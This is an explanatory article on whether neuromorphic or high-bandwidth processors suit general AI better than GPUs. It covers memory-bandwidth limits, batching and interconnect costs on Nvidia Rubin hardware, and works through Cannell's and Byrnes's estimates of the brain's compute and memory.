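# Neuromorphic and high-bandwidth computers as hardware for general intelligence, compared with GPUs

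## How a GPU runs a neural network and where it has to wait

Engineers have proposed neuromorphic computers and high-bandwidth AI processors, mostly since the 2010s, as alternatives to the graphics processing unit (GPU). A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units that work in step and draw their data mainly from separate memory chips beside the processor. Its makers designed it for video games, and it turned out to suit neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs bring in roughly 80 percent of revenue from AI processors.

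The alternatives to GPUs put memory beside or inside many small processing units, called cores, and join the cores with fast connections. Their builders have often presented them as hardware for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Some writers define AGI more narrowly. In slides from January 2026, the Stanford computer architect John Hennessy tentatively defined it as "broad reasoning at human-expert level" and judged it still some way off, because no model had reached 40 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many disciplines. Those scores don't cover models released since, and the exam tests only part of the work that the wider definition covers.

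Whether other hardware could bring AGI closer depends on what slows a GPU down. When a language model writes text, the GPU spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory and very little doing arithmetic.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a stored number, called a weight, and adds up the products. A weight roughly corresponds to the strength of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. A simple function then adjusts the sum, for instance by turning negative numbers into zero, and passes the output to neurons in the next layer. Since all the neurons in a layer take the same inputs, a computer can compute their sums as one large matrix multiplication, and most of the arithmetic hardware in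 an AI chip is there to do this.

Training sets the network's weights. The computer runs the network on example text, measures the error in its predictions, works out what small change to each weight would have reduced that error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over a very large amount of text. It processes many passages together, so it uses each weight it fetches in many multiplications before fetching the next. Inference means running the network after training, with the weights fixed.

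A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text about as long as a short word. Inference has two phases. In the first, the model reads the user's prompt and can process all its tokens in parallel. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) likens this phase to training. In the second, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Every token has to pass through every layer of the model, and the GPU's on-chip memory is far too small to hold all the layers. The GPU therefore loads the weights of one layer, uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, overwrites them with the weights of the next layer, and starts again from the first layer for the next token.

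For every token, the GPU also rereads the key-value cache, which stores data computed from the conversation so far. Patel and Singh calculate that for a model with 70 billion weights, the cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes (GB) after about 4,000 tokens of conversation and 43 GB after 128,000.

### Inside a Rubin GPU

Rubin is Nvidia's current GPU generation, which the company began producing in volume in 2026. According to Nvidia's July 2026 architecture description, the GPU joins two pieces of silicon, each as big as chip-making equipment can print at once, into a single processor with 336 billion transistors. It does arithmetic in 224 blocks containing a total of 896 Tensor Cores, which are circuits that multiply small tiles of a matrix. On one-byte numbers, the whole GPU can do 17.5 quadrillion operations per second.

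The Tensor Cores take their numbers from SRAM, fast memory built into the processor chip. Some of it is inside the 224 blocks, and some is in a larger pool that the blocks share. SRAM takes up a lot of silicon per byte, so most of the data is stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. According to NVIDIA's current specification table, a Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM and can read it at 19.2 terabytes (TB) per second.

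That second figure is the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a processor can read from its memory. Latency is the delay before requested data begins to arrive. According to Hennessy's slides, HBM has 15 times the bandwidth per channel of ordinary server memory, with similar or slightly worse latency. Latency hardly matters for reading weights, because the GPU reads them in a fixed order and can request each block well before it needs it.

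In rough outline, the GPU starts a layer by copying a slice of its weights from HBM into the shared SRAM and from there into the blocks. The Tensor Cores multiply the slice by the inputs and add the products to running totals. The finished totals stay in fast memory, if they fit, as inputs to the next layer, and new weights replace the old ones.

Large models need more than one GPU. Nvidia's NVLink connections between GPUs carry 3 TB per second for each Rubin GPU, counting both directions together. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, switches connect every GPU to every other in a single hop, according to Nvidia's account of the platform. The rack has 20.7 TB of HBM, 1,400 TB per second of memory bandwidth and 216 TB per second of link bandwidth. Each GPU has 0.45 TB per second for traffic that leaves the rack. A Rubin GPU can thus read its own memory more than six times as fast as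 it can exchange data with other GPUs in the rack, and more than forty times as fast as it can exchange data with another rack.

Nvidia's published bandwidth figures are inconsistent. The July description still gives 22 TB per second for the memory and 3.6 TB per second for NVLink. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* traces the lower figures to an unannounced edit of the product pages in September 2026, shortly before large shipments were due. Nvidia gave no reason for the change. The lower figures are safer to use, though they too are peak ratings rather than measurements.

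### One user, one GPU

Take as a yardstick a language model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, and suppose that the computer reads all of them for every token. The weights fill 70 GB, so they fit easily in one Rubin GPU. The time to read them once is

70 GB ÷ 19.2 TB per second ≈ 3.6 milliseconds,

which gives one user at most about 274 tokens per second. (At the earlier 22 TB per second it would have been 3.2 milliseconds and 314 tokens.) The arithmetic for one token comes to 140 billion operations, two per weight, and a Rubin GPU can do that in 8 microseconds. It could finish the sums some 450 times over in the time it takes to fetch the numbers.

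Engineers describe this with the roofline model, which Patel and Singh use throughout their review. A chip's speed on a task is either its peak arithmetic rate P or its memory bandwidth B multiplied by the number of operations the task performs per byte read, whichever is smaller. Bandwidth sets the limit when the task performs fewer than P/B operations per byte. P/B is about 910 for Rubin, while the yardstick model performs two operations per byte when generating text for one user.

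Simulations of GPUs agree with the arithmetic. *SPAD* (2025), a design study for inference chips, found that removing half the cores from a simulated Nvidia H100, a GPU introduced in 2022, increased the time to write a token by only 22 percent. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a modelling study from Nvidia's research division, found that the matrix hardware does useful work at most 1 percent of the time when there are few users.

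Moving data between memory and processor takes longer than computing on it, a problem known as the memory wall. An older name is the von Neumann bottleneck, after John von Neumann, whose 1940s design separates memory and processor and connects them by a narrow channel. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has widened for years. Ma and Patterson report that between 2012 and 2022 the high-precision arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

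The ceiling of 274 tokens per second applies only to this model, and software can raise it. Patel and Singh describe methods that compress weights to four bits, half a byte, with little loss of accuracy, which would double the ceiling. Many recent models are also "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their weights, so the GPU has less to read. This benefit shrinks as more users share the GPU, because different tokens use different experts. By a formula in *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), if each token uses one expert in 32, a GPU serving 100 users together still reads about 96 percent of the experts' weights at every step.

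Speed for a single user matters more now that models reason at length before they answer. A user waits 73 seconds for a model to write 20,000 tokens of reasoning at 274 tokens per second.

### Many users on one GPU

Once a weight is on the chip, the GPU can use it for more than one conversation. Operators therefore group users into batches and compute everyone's next token in one pass over the weights. According to Erdil, arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights when the batch size equals the number of bytes per weight times the arithmetic rate, divided by twice the bandwidth. For the yardstick model on Rubin, that is about 456 users. By this simple formula, adding users up to that point does not make the pass take longer.

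In practice each user brings a key-value cache, which the GPU has to read as well and which no other user can share. At 1.3 GB per user, the yardstick model on one Rubin GPU behaves like this:

| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 3.7 ms | 269 | 269 |
| 10 | 83 GB | 4.3 ms | 231 | 2,300 |
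| 50 | 135 GB | 7.0 ms | 142 | 7,100 |
| 100 | 200 GB | 10.4 ms | 96 | 9,600 |

Total output rises about 36-fold from the top row to the bottom, while each user's speed falls to a little over a third of its top-row value. No user gets faster output in a batch than they would alone on the GPU. Long conversations quickly reduce the gain in total output. With 128,000 tokens of context per user, only five users fit into the 288 GB, and each gets about 67 tokens per second.

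Batching still improves efficiency so much that nobody concerned about cost would run a large GPU for one person. Davies and colleagues modelled a 70-billion-weight network running with short contexts on 128 chips. Lowering each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second raised output per watt nearly thirtyfold.

### Many GPUs for one user

Serving one user faster requires getting the weights to the arithmetic units faster, and the obvious method is to spread the weights over several GPUs that all read at once. One way to do this is to give each GPU a few complete layers, so that each token passes through the GPUs in turn. This makes room for larger models and more users, but only one GPU at a time works on any given token, so a single user gets no speedup. The other way is to cut every layer into pieces, one for each GPU, which divides the reading time by the number of GPUs. However,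 each GPU then has only part of the sums for a layer, so several times in each layer they all have to stop, exchange partial results and add them up.

Davies and colleagues put this into a short formula. The time per token is either the arithmetic time or the memory time, whichever is longer, plus the time spent synchronising. They assume three synchronisations per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds among fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds among more. If the yardstick model has 80 layers, as real models of its size do, it needs 240 synchronisations per token:

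| Rubin GPUs | Reading weights | Synchronising | Tokens per second, one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,646 µs | none | 274 |
| 8 | 456 µs | 48 µs | about 1,990 |
| 72 | 51 µs | 360 µs | about 2,440 |

The full rack has nine times as many GPUs as the group of eight but is only 23 percent faster. Its GPUs spend nearly nine tenths of the time waiting for the interconnect, the links that carry data between them.

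Erdil, writing for the research group Epoch, is more pessimistic about the links, assuming four synchronisations per layer and a delay that grows as more GPUs join. With the yardstick model and Rubin's bandwidth, his formula gives a maximum of about 660 tokens per second with five GPUs, and adding more GPUs slows the user's answer. The two estimates differ almost fourfold for the same chip and model, entirely because they make different assumptions about how often the GPUs synchronise and how long each synchronisation takes. Nvidia's single-hop switches should favour the faster estimate, but both are calculations rather than measurements.

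Erdil's result implies that, for large models, the shortest possible time per token is about 3 · S^(2/3) · R^(1/3), where R is the time one GPU needs to read all the weights and S is the number of synchronisations multiplied by the delay of one hop between GPUs. Doubling the memory bandwidth halves R but shortens the time per token by only 21 percent, while halving the delay on the links shortens it by 37 percent.

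Speed levels off in the same way on older hardware. SIGOPS's *Wafer-Scale AI Compute* reports that a model with 8 billion weights ran at 78 tokens per second on one Nvidia A100 GPU and at 260 on eight, which is 3.3 times the speed with eight times the hardware. The speed fell with sixteen GPUs, which had to communicate between two servers over a slower network.

### Why leaving the chip costs so much

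A GPU waits for memory and for other GPUs because of limits at the edge of the chip. Inside a chip, signals travel along short, fine wires, and there is room for an immense number of them. A signal leaving the chip takes more charge to drive because it passes through a much larger contact and a longer wire, and only a limited number of contacts fit along the edge. A stack of HBM4, the newest type of HBM, has 2,048 data connections. At the standard 8 gigabits per second per connection, each stack delivers about 2 TB per second, and Rubin's eight stacks would deliver 16.4 TB per second. The listed 19.2 TB per second requires each connection to run at 9.4 gigabits per second, and the original figure of 22 TB per second would have required 10.7. TechRadar cites a report that memory suppliers struggled to reach that speed.

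Fetching data also takes more energy than computing with it. Hennessy's slides give 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for multiplying two 16-bit numbers, 10 to 100 for fetching a value from memory on the chip, and 1,300 to 2,600 for fetching one from separate memory chips. These figures are for an older manufacturing process and ordinary memory. HBM uses less energy, moving about 41 GB per joule by Ma and Patterson's estimate for HBM4, so reading the yardstick model's weights once takes about 1.7 joules. The multiplications would take less than 0.1 joules even at the older figure. Sending data between chips also uses more energy. According to SIGOPS, communication within a piece of silicon is 10 to 100 times as energy-efficient as communication across a circuit board.

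SRAM is fast but holds too little to store a large model on one chip. An H100 has about 50 megabytes of shared SRAM, less than a thousandth of what the yardstick model needs. Davies and colleagues modelled a chip the same size as their HBM chip but with all its data in SRAM. It had 29 times the bandwidth, at 117 TB per second, but held only half a gigabyte, compared with 96 for the HBM chip. The yardstick model would fill about 137 of these SRAM chips, which could read all its weights in under 5 microseconds. If they then synchronised as slowly as the 72 GPUs in the table, one user would get about 2,700 tokens per second, hardly more than with the Rubin rack. An SRAM machine therefore also needs unusually fast connections between chips to benefit from its bandwidth.

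SRAM is also expensive at ordinary user speeds, where the same study found SRAM designs nearly ten times less cost-effective than HBM. At the very highest speeds, on a small model with short conversations, they were at least ten times more cost-effective. Nvidia sells HBM-based GPUs, so its researchers' preference for them calls for some caution, but Ma and Patterson, who work for Google, also conclude that SRAM alone is too small for today's language models. However, they find that HBM's price per gigabyte rose by a factor of 1.35 between 2023 and 2025, and Patel and Singh cite a forecast that the memory shortage that began in 2025 will last at least until the end of 2027.

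### Two families of alternative

Neuromorphic machines are modeled on the brain, which has no separate memory to fetch from and runs on about 20 watts. They usually keep memory inside each core, with each weight next to the circuit that uses it, and their units send messages only when they have a signal to send. Jung, Kalcher and colleagues (2023), in *Neuromorphic Computing*, use the word for systems that communicate through spikes, the brief all-or-nothing signals that nerve cells send one another, and whose units are active only while receiving or emitting one. Other engineers apply it to any chip that borrows the brain's layout, with or without spikes. The broader sense is more useful because several well-known projects began with spikes and later moved away from them. If most units have nothing to send at a given moment, most of the data should not have to move. The saving is much smaller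 in a network where every neuron produces a new number at every step, as in an ordinary language model. Patel and Singh consider neuromorphic hardware promising but not ready for production at the scale of the leading models.

High-bandwidth machines run an ordinary neural network but change where its weights are stored. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes the two best-known designs, both of which serve weights from SRAM. Groq spreads a model over many chips, and its compiler fixes in advance what each chip does in every clock cycle, which makes communication between the chips much more predictable. Cerebras makes one processor out of an entire silicon wafer, so data that would normally travel between chips stays on the wafer. Ma and Patterson note that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory of both designs and that both companies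 later had to add external memory. Nvidia now offers racks of Groq-based chips to work beside its Rubin racks.

High-bandwidth and neuromorphic machines could matter to AGI for different reasons. A high-bandwidth machine can run the same model as a GPU, with the same weights, and answer faster. Training gains less because it already performs many operations on each byte it loads from memory. Such a machine would therefore matter to AGI only if speed or cost is what holds current models back. Advocates of neuromorphic machines usually make a bolder claim, that general intelligence needs a kind of network, or a number of connections, that GPUs cannot run well enough to be useful.

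## The argument that general intelligence needs brain-like hardware

The bolder claim starts from the brain, the only known system with general intelligence. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and each one stores the strength of a connection and computes with it. If an AI needs a network that large and has to use most of it from moment to moment, a processor that fetches its weights from separate memory seems poorly suited to running it. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, has argued along these lines since 2011. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks one gaming GPU would probably be enough for general intelligence.

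### How much memory a machine reaches in one step

Cannell's 2011 argument compared how much of their memory brains and GPUs can reach at once. A person understands a sentence in about a second, time for only a few dozen neural steps, and Cannell held that the brain matches the sentence against its whole memory in that time. A high-end GPU of 2011 could fetch about 100 of its billion bytes of memory in one clock cycle. Holding 100 TB, Cannell's figure for the brain's memory, would take 100,000 such GPUs, which together would fetch 10 MB per cycle. On Cannell's account, the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would reach all 100 TB at once.

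The brain reads ten million times as much memory per step as the 100,000 GPUs. Most of that gap disappears when reads are counted per second, because a GPU's clock cycle lasts about a billionth of a second and a neuron's step about a hundredth. The GPUs would read 10,000 TB per second, enough to go through the whole memory 100 times. Cannell accepted this and expected a cortex simulated on GPUs to run at about human speed. He wanted different hardware because he thought dedicated circuits could run a million times faster.

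He proposed to build those circuits from memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through them, so each can store a weight. Hewlett-Packard hoped to sell memristor memory by 2013, and Cannell estimated that enough of it for a brain would cost about $200,000. Twelve years after the essay, he wrote that memristors had been mostly hype and that the industry had built big GPU clusters instead.

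Those clusters now hold much more, and they read it at about the rate Cannell assumed for the brain. At peak ratings, a Rubin GPU can read all 288 GB of its HBM in 15 milliseconds, or 67 times per second. Any group of Rubin GPUs large enough to store a brain-sized network could therefore read every weight at the same rate.

### Cannell's estimates for a whole brain

*Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022) replaced the early sketch with a long set of estimates. Cannell gives the brain 200 trillion synapses that store about 5 bits each, or 125 TB in total. An average synapse passes on a signal about once every two seconds, and he counts each signal as one to ten low-precision multiplications. By this count, the brain does between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion operations per second. A 2021 GPU could roughly match that speed but had less than a thousandth of the brain's memory.

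Cannell also estimated the energy needed to move the weights. In a large GPU, about 3 centimetres separate the memory chips from the arithmetic units. Moving a bit one millimetre along a wire takes about 100 femtojoules, so moving all 125 TB over that distance takes 3 kilojoules, and doing so 100 times per second takes 300 kilowatts. Using Ma and Patterson's figure for HBM4, 41 GB per joule, the result is 305 kilowatts. The brain avoids using this energy because its weights stay in place. Only the neurons' outputs travel long distances, and there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than weights.

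The 300-kilowatt estimate is based on reading every weight 100 times per second, but Cannell also estimates that a synapse is active only once every two seconds. A program that fetched weights only for neurons that had just fired would do 1/200 as many reads and use about 1.5 kilowatts for them. GPUs handle this selective reading badly, and Cannell and Byrnes later argued over how much that matters.

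Cannell's model for a better machine is the crossbar, in which parallel wires carry a layer's inputs as voltages and a second set of wires runs across them. At each crossing sits a small device whose conductance represents one weight. By Ohm's law, the current through the device equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance, so each device performs one multiplication. The currents flowing into each output wire add up, so the crossbar computes all the sums for a layer at once without moving any weights. But Cannell calculates that an analog multiplication as accurate as eight-bit arithmetic needs about 100,000 electrons or ions, which limits how small the devices can be.

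With batching, many copies of the network could share each read of the weights from memory. Cannell estimated that 1,000 GPUs from 2021 had enough memory for one brain-sized network and could run about 1,000 copies of it side by side. By the same arithmetic, reading 100 TB of weights 100 times per second takes about 520 Rubin GPUs, and their arithmetic units could serve about 450 copies, a little under one per GPU. Each copy would run at human speed, and making one run ten times faster would take ten times the bandwidth.

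In 2022, Cannell estimated that people who knew how the brain learns could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 GPUs in a month or less, for about $1 million. In the comments, he said the main obstacle was missing knowledge and predicted that the first AGI would run on GPUs. He expected brain-like hardware to take over later because it would be cheaper and faster. He argued that, for the same price, brain-like hardware could run 1,000 different minds at 100 times human speed, while GPUs could run 1,000 copies of a single mind at human speed. He also expected GPU designs to reach a limit on energy efficiency, after which only chips that compute inside their memory could keep improving.

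Cannell uses "neuromorphic" broadly, for nearly any chip that combines memory and computation. One reader compared this to calling aeroplanes "birdomorphic" because they have wings. A machine that keeps ordinary weights in SRAM beside its arithmetic units partly meets his definition, but current ones are much too small for a brain. The SRAM design that Davies and colleagues modelled has half a gigabyte per chip, so 100 TB of weights would fill 200,000 chips.

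### A dispute about wires

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argued that the brain already works close to the physical limits of energy efficiency, which would leave little room for any machine to do better. His estimate for wires started from the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit. He treated a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses at least that much energy to copy the bit from its neighbour. This gave a minimum of about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

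In a prize contest to check the claims, one winner calculated that 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum. Byrnes, another winner, objected that the voltage in a short wire rises everywhere at almost the same moment, so the wire doesn't copy a bit from tile to tile. The organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that the tile model was probably invalid, but still found Cannell's account of the trade-offs in computer design sensible.

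Wires on real chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, for engineering reasons. The 300-kilowatt figure is therefore a fair estimate for present hardware, but physics doesn't require that much power.

### Byrnes's case for one gaming GPU

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) estimates the hardware needed to run an AGI that can invent science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could, once people have spent a few years making the program efficient. Byrnes gave a 75 percent probability that one RTX 4090, then Nvidia's top gaming GPU, could run such a system at human speed. He gave an 85 percent probability that a gaming computer from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

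Byrnes begins with a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which estimates that the brain has 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion synaptic events per second and allows 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each. Byrnes thinks the evidence supports at most 100 trillion events per second and that one operation for each is enough. That gives 100 trillion operations per second, which he considers a very conservative upper bound. The RTX 4090 can do 83 trillion per second.

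Byrnes calls the bound conservative because a program doesn't have to copy the brain neuron by neuron. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication takes vastly more work. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that reproduces its behaviour almost perfectly needs a 3-gigahertz computer, while less faithful ones played the same games well on 25-megahertz computers. Byrnes guesses that understanding the brain's method, instead of simulating its parts, could reduce the computing needed by a factor of 100, though he admits that he gives no justification for the number. A comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* makes the related point that Carlsmith's method estimates the computing needed to model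 the brain's mechanisms, not how much computation the brain itself performs.

Neurons are also slow, which restricts the methods a brain can use. One critic of Cannell gave the example of a programmer who has to compute the sine of a number in two clock cycles. The only way is to look up the answer in a huge stored table. With 200 cycles, a short program can compute it using almost no memory. A brain that has to recognise an object in a few dozen steps may likewise be using a lot of memory to save time, and a chip a million times faster has less need to do so.

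#### How much the brain stores

Cannell's figure of 125 TB assumes that every synapse holds its own information. Byrnes thinks the brain stores about a ten-thousandth of that, based on a comparison with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He guesses that GPT-3's 175 billion weights would compress to about 100 GB, and that GPT-3 contains 100 times as much knowledge as one person about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and other subjects that people write about. One person's knowledge of those subjects would then take up about 1 GB. If that fills a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores about 10 GB, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, he notes that a person would have to store 100 bits every second for 25 years to reach 10 GB, which seems to him too high if anything.

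The brain could need so many synapses to store so few bits because a synapse computes as well as stores. If a fact has to enter 1,000 different calculations, the brain may need 1,000 synapses to hold it. For example, each small patch of the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges for its own part of the visual field, whereas an image-recognition program stores one edge detector and applies it everywhere.

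An RTX 4090 reads about 1 TB per second, so it could go through 10 GB of knowledge 100 times per second. Byrnes doubts that thinking requires reading all of it that often. People often need a hint before they remember something, which suggests that most of what they know is inactive at any moment.

Byrnes revised the estimate in June 2024 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books alone might take up 3 GB, and Peek also memorised phone books, which compress poorly. Byrnes now prefers to say that the brain stores at most about 100 GB. He kept his probabilities, but the new limit is a bigger problem for his example, the RTX 4090, than he acknowledges. That GPU has only 24 GB of memory, and reading 100 GB at its memory bandwidth would take a tenth of a second. One Rubin GPU could easily hold 100 GB and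 read it 190 times per second.

#### What the energy would cost

Cannell puts much weight on energy, while Byrnes gives it very little. A chip that needed 1,000 times as much power as the brain for the same work would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $2 an hour, plus a little for cooling, and $2 is less than the minimum wage where Byrnes lives. Cannell made a similar point in the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, where he put the cost of a human worker at 10,000 to 100,000 times the cost of the energy a body uses. Needing 1,000 times as much power therefore wouldn't make AGI too expensive for office work, but it would matter for battery-powered robots, or for running billions of AGIs on the world's present power supply.

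Byrnes has since gone further, guessing in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level AGI from scratch as well as to run it. His guess assumes a learning method that nobody has invented yet, since he thinks language models are the wrong approach. He and Cannell agree that the brain does something that 2023's AI systems did not, but Cannell thinks much of the difference lies in the size of the network, while Byrnes thinks it lies in the algorithm.

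### Sparse and dense computation

Cannell, replying in the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, accepted Byrnes's figure of 100 trillion synaptic events per second but denied that a GPU can reach its rated speed on them. The rating applies to dense computation, in which a block of weights is multiplied by a block of inputs and every product counts. The brain is sparse. In the cortex, neighbouring neurons have at most a tenth of the connections they could have. A dense matrix for the same neurons would have 1,000 trillion entries, most of them zero. Multiplying all of them 100 times per second would take 100 quadrillion operations per second, 1,000 times Byrnes's figure.

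The GPU could instead skip the zeros and fetch only the weights it needs. Memory bandwidth would then be the limit, as it is when a GPU generates text for a single user. At one byte per event, 100 trillion events per second require 100 TB per second. An RTX 4090 reads 1 TB per second, so Cannell concluded that the job takes 100 of them.

A hundred cards would provide enough bandwidth but not enough memory. They hold 2.4 TB in total, while 100 trillion one-byte weights take up 100 TB, which would fill about 4,200 cards. Six Rubin GPUs would provide the bandwidth, but storing the weights would take about 350. Another commenter, an engineer who works on inference chips, also found that memory was the limiting factor. Starting from 68 TB of weights, the engineer estimated that the system would need 960 Nvidia A100 GPUs and cost perhaps $50 million in total, which large AI companies could easily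 afford.

All these totals assume that the AGI has about as many weights as the brain has synapses, an assumption Byrnes rejects. Cannell replied that a more compact network needs more computation. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in its weights, but it has to use all of them to work out the colour of a single point. A large table takes much more memory but finds the colour in a few steps. He thinks the brain's language areas and a language model compute much the same thing, the brain with a large, sparse circuit and the model with a small, dense one.

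Byrnes compared the arithmetic done by GPT-3 and the brain. He estimated that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 take 300 billion operations. For the brain, he considered a third of a second of thought in the tenth of the cortex that stores this kind of knowledge. If the whole cortex does 100 trillion operations per second, that thought takes about 3 trillion, ten times as many as the two passes through GPT-3. Cannell counted about 800 billion for GPT-3 and between 300 billion and 3 trillion for the brain, and called them the same within the uncertainty. These comparisons are loose because nobody knows how much thought corresponds to one pass through GPT-3. Still, neither set of figures shows that having more synapses saves the brain much arithmetic.

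Cannell's remaining argument is that a larger network learns more from each example, so the brain, which sees relatively few words in a lifetime, benefits from having many synapses. Developers of language models have plenty of text but little memory, so they train smaller networks for longer. *Brain Efficiency* puts GPT-3's training text at about 100 billion words and an older person's at about 10 billion, a factor of ten, while Cannell's comments a year later put the factor between 100 and nearly 1,000. Byrnes called the argument coherent but mostly wrong. He attributes people's quick learning to the brain's learning rules and its built-in assumptions about the world.

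Neither could settle whether a mind that keeps learning needs much more storage than its knowledge takes up. Byrnes's 2024 corrections move somewhat closer to Cannell's view. He now suggests that the brain uses most of its capacity to keep track of a vast number of unlikely guesses, in case one turns out to be right. Similarly, machine-learning engineers get a better small network by training a large one and compressing it than by training a small one directly. Byrnes still guesses that the extra capacity matters in fewer than 1 percent of synaptic events.

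Running 450 copies on 520 Rubin GPUs also depends on all the copies using the same weights. If each copy changed its weights as it learned from its own experience, each would need its own 100 TB, which takes about 350 GPUs to store. Byrnes considers continuous learning "absolutely critical for real AGI", and he can still expect one gaming GPU to be enough only because he thinks AGI needs few weights.

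The number of operations per synapse is also uncertain. Byrnes uses about one per second, while David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as "davidad", estimates about 1,000, mostly because of the chemistry involved in learning. Dalrymple's estimate implies that the brain does 100 quadrillion operations per second, far more than a gaming GPU could do in 2023. Six Rubin GPUs can now do that many one-byte operations per second, so on current hardware the number of weights is the more important unknown.

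### The Dimensionality Gap

*The Dimensionality Gap* (March 2026), an unreviewed preprint, presents a more formal version of the argument. It derives three lower bounds on the resources needed to simulate a brain on conventional chips, assuming 86 billion neurons that each connect to 7,000 others and fire about once per second.

The bandwidth requirement is the simplest. Each time a neuron fires, the computer has to update its 7,000 targets, and for each one it reads a four-byte weight and writes a four-byte result:

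86 billion × 1 per second × 7,000 × 8 bytes ≈ 4,800 TB per second.

The preprint compares this with one Nvidia H100, which reads 3.35 TB per second, and finds a 1,400-fold shortfall. The same load would take about 250 Rubin GPUs, or three and a half racks (about 220 GPUs at Nvidia's earlier figure of 22 TB per second each). Storing the weights takes more GPUs than reading them at this rate. The preprint allows 400 TB for the weights, which would fill about 1,400 Rubin GPUs.

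These numbers assume that the memory delivers data at full speed. A neuron's targets lie scattered through memory, and the preprint cites a range of 1 to 10 percent of peak speed for scattered access, which raises the total to between 2,500 and 25,000 Rubin GPUs. Storing each neuron's 7,000 outgoing weights side by side could avoid part of this loss, since only the results would be scattered. But the preprint's 8 bytes don't include the address of each target, which takes 37 bits to identify one neuron among 86 billion.

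The preprint's inputs are also inconsistent. Its 86 billion neurons with 7,000 connections each make 600 trillion synapses, but elsewhere it uses 100 trillion. With the smaller number, the requirement falls to 800 TB per second, or about 42 Rubin GPUs at full speed. If neurons fire only once every ten seconds, the preprint's lower estimate, the original requirement of 4,800 TB per second falls to 480, or 25 GPUs.

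#### The cost of a flat chip

The communication argument compares a flat chip with a three-dimensional brain. If a brain of N neurons is cut in half, the number of connections that can pass through the cut grows with the cut's area, as N^(2/3). On a flat chip, connections have to cross a line, whose capacity grows only as N^(1/2). The preprint multiplies the ratio of the two, N^(1/6), by the 7,000 connections per neuron to get the extra data movements.

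The sixth root of 86 billion is about 66, but the preprint gives 660, so this result and everything calculated from it are ten times too large.

Even the corrected figure is hard to apply to a GPU cluster, because the preprint counts a separate message for every synapse. A cluster can instead send each rack one message per spike, and the GPUs there can look up which of their neurons it affects. At 8 bytes per message, 86 billion spikes per second come to 0.7 TB per second into each rack, while a Rubin rack's external links can carry about 32 TB per second. Cannell relied on the same fact when he contrasted the few outputs of neurons with the many weights.

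#### The energy gap

The preprint divides the H100's 700 watts by 10 trillion operations per second and reports about 60 picojoules per operation. The brain's 20 watts and 100 trillion operations per second give 0.2 picojoules per operation, so the preprint calculates a 300-fold gap and estimates it will take about 40 years to close.

The H100's speed looks about 100 times too low. Cannell, in a passage that *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes, puts GPUs of 2022, the year Nvidia introduced the H100, at up to 1,000 trillion low-precision operations per second. That gives 0.7 picojoules per operation, only 3.5 times the brain's figure. Corrected, the preprint's main numbers change as follows:

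| Quantity | As printed | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth root of 86 billion | 660 | 66 |
| Extra data movements per firing neuron | 4.6 million | 465,000 |
| Energy per H100 operation | 60 picojoules | 0.7 picojoules |
| Energy per operation compared with the brain | 300 times | 3.5 times |
| Power for 100 trillion operations per second, arithmetic only | 6 kilowatts | 70 watts |

Most of the real energy gap comes from memory access, as in ordinary inference. At Ma and Patterson's figure of 41 GB per joule, moving 8 bytes takes 195 picojoules, nearly 1,000 times the energy the brain uses for a synaptic operation. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses each passing on one signal per second would need about 20 kilowatts, the thousandfold penalty that Byrnes priced at $2 an hour. A real machine would use more, because GPUs also draw power for other things. The preprint's 1,400 H100s would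 draw about a megawatt, or $100 an hour at the same price.

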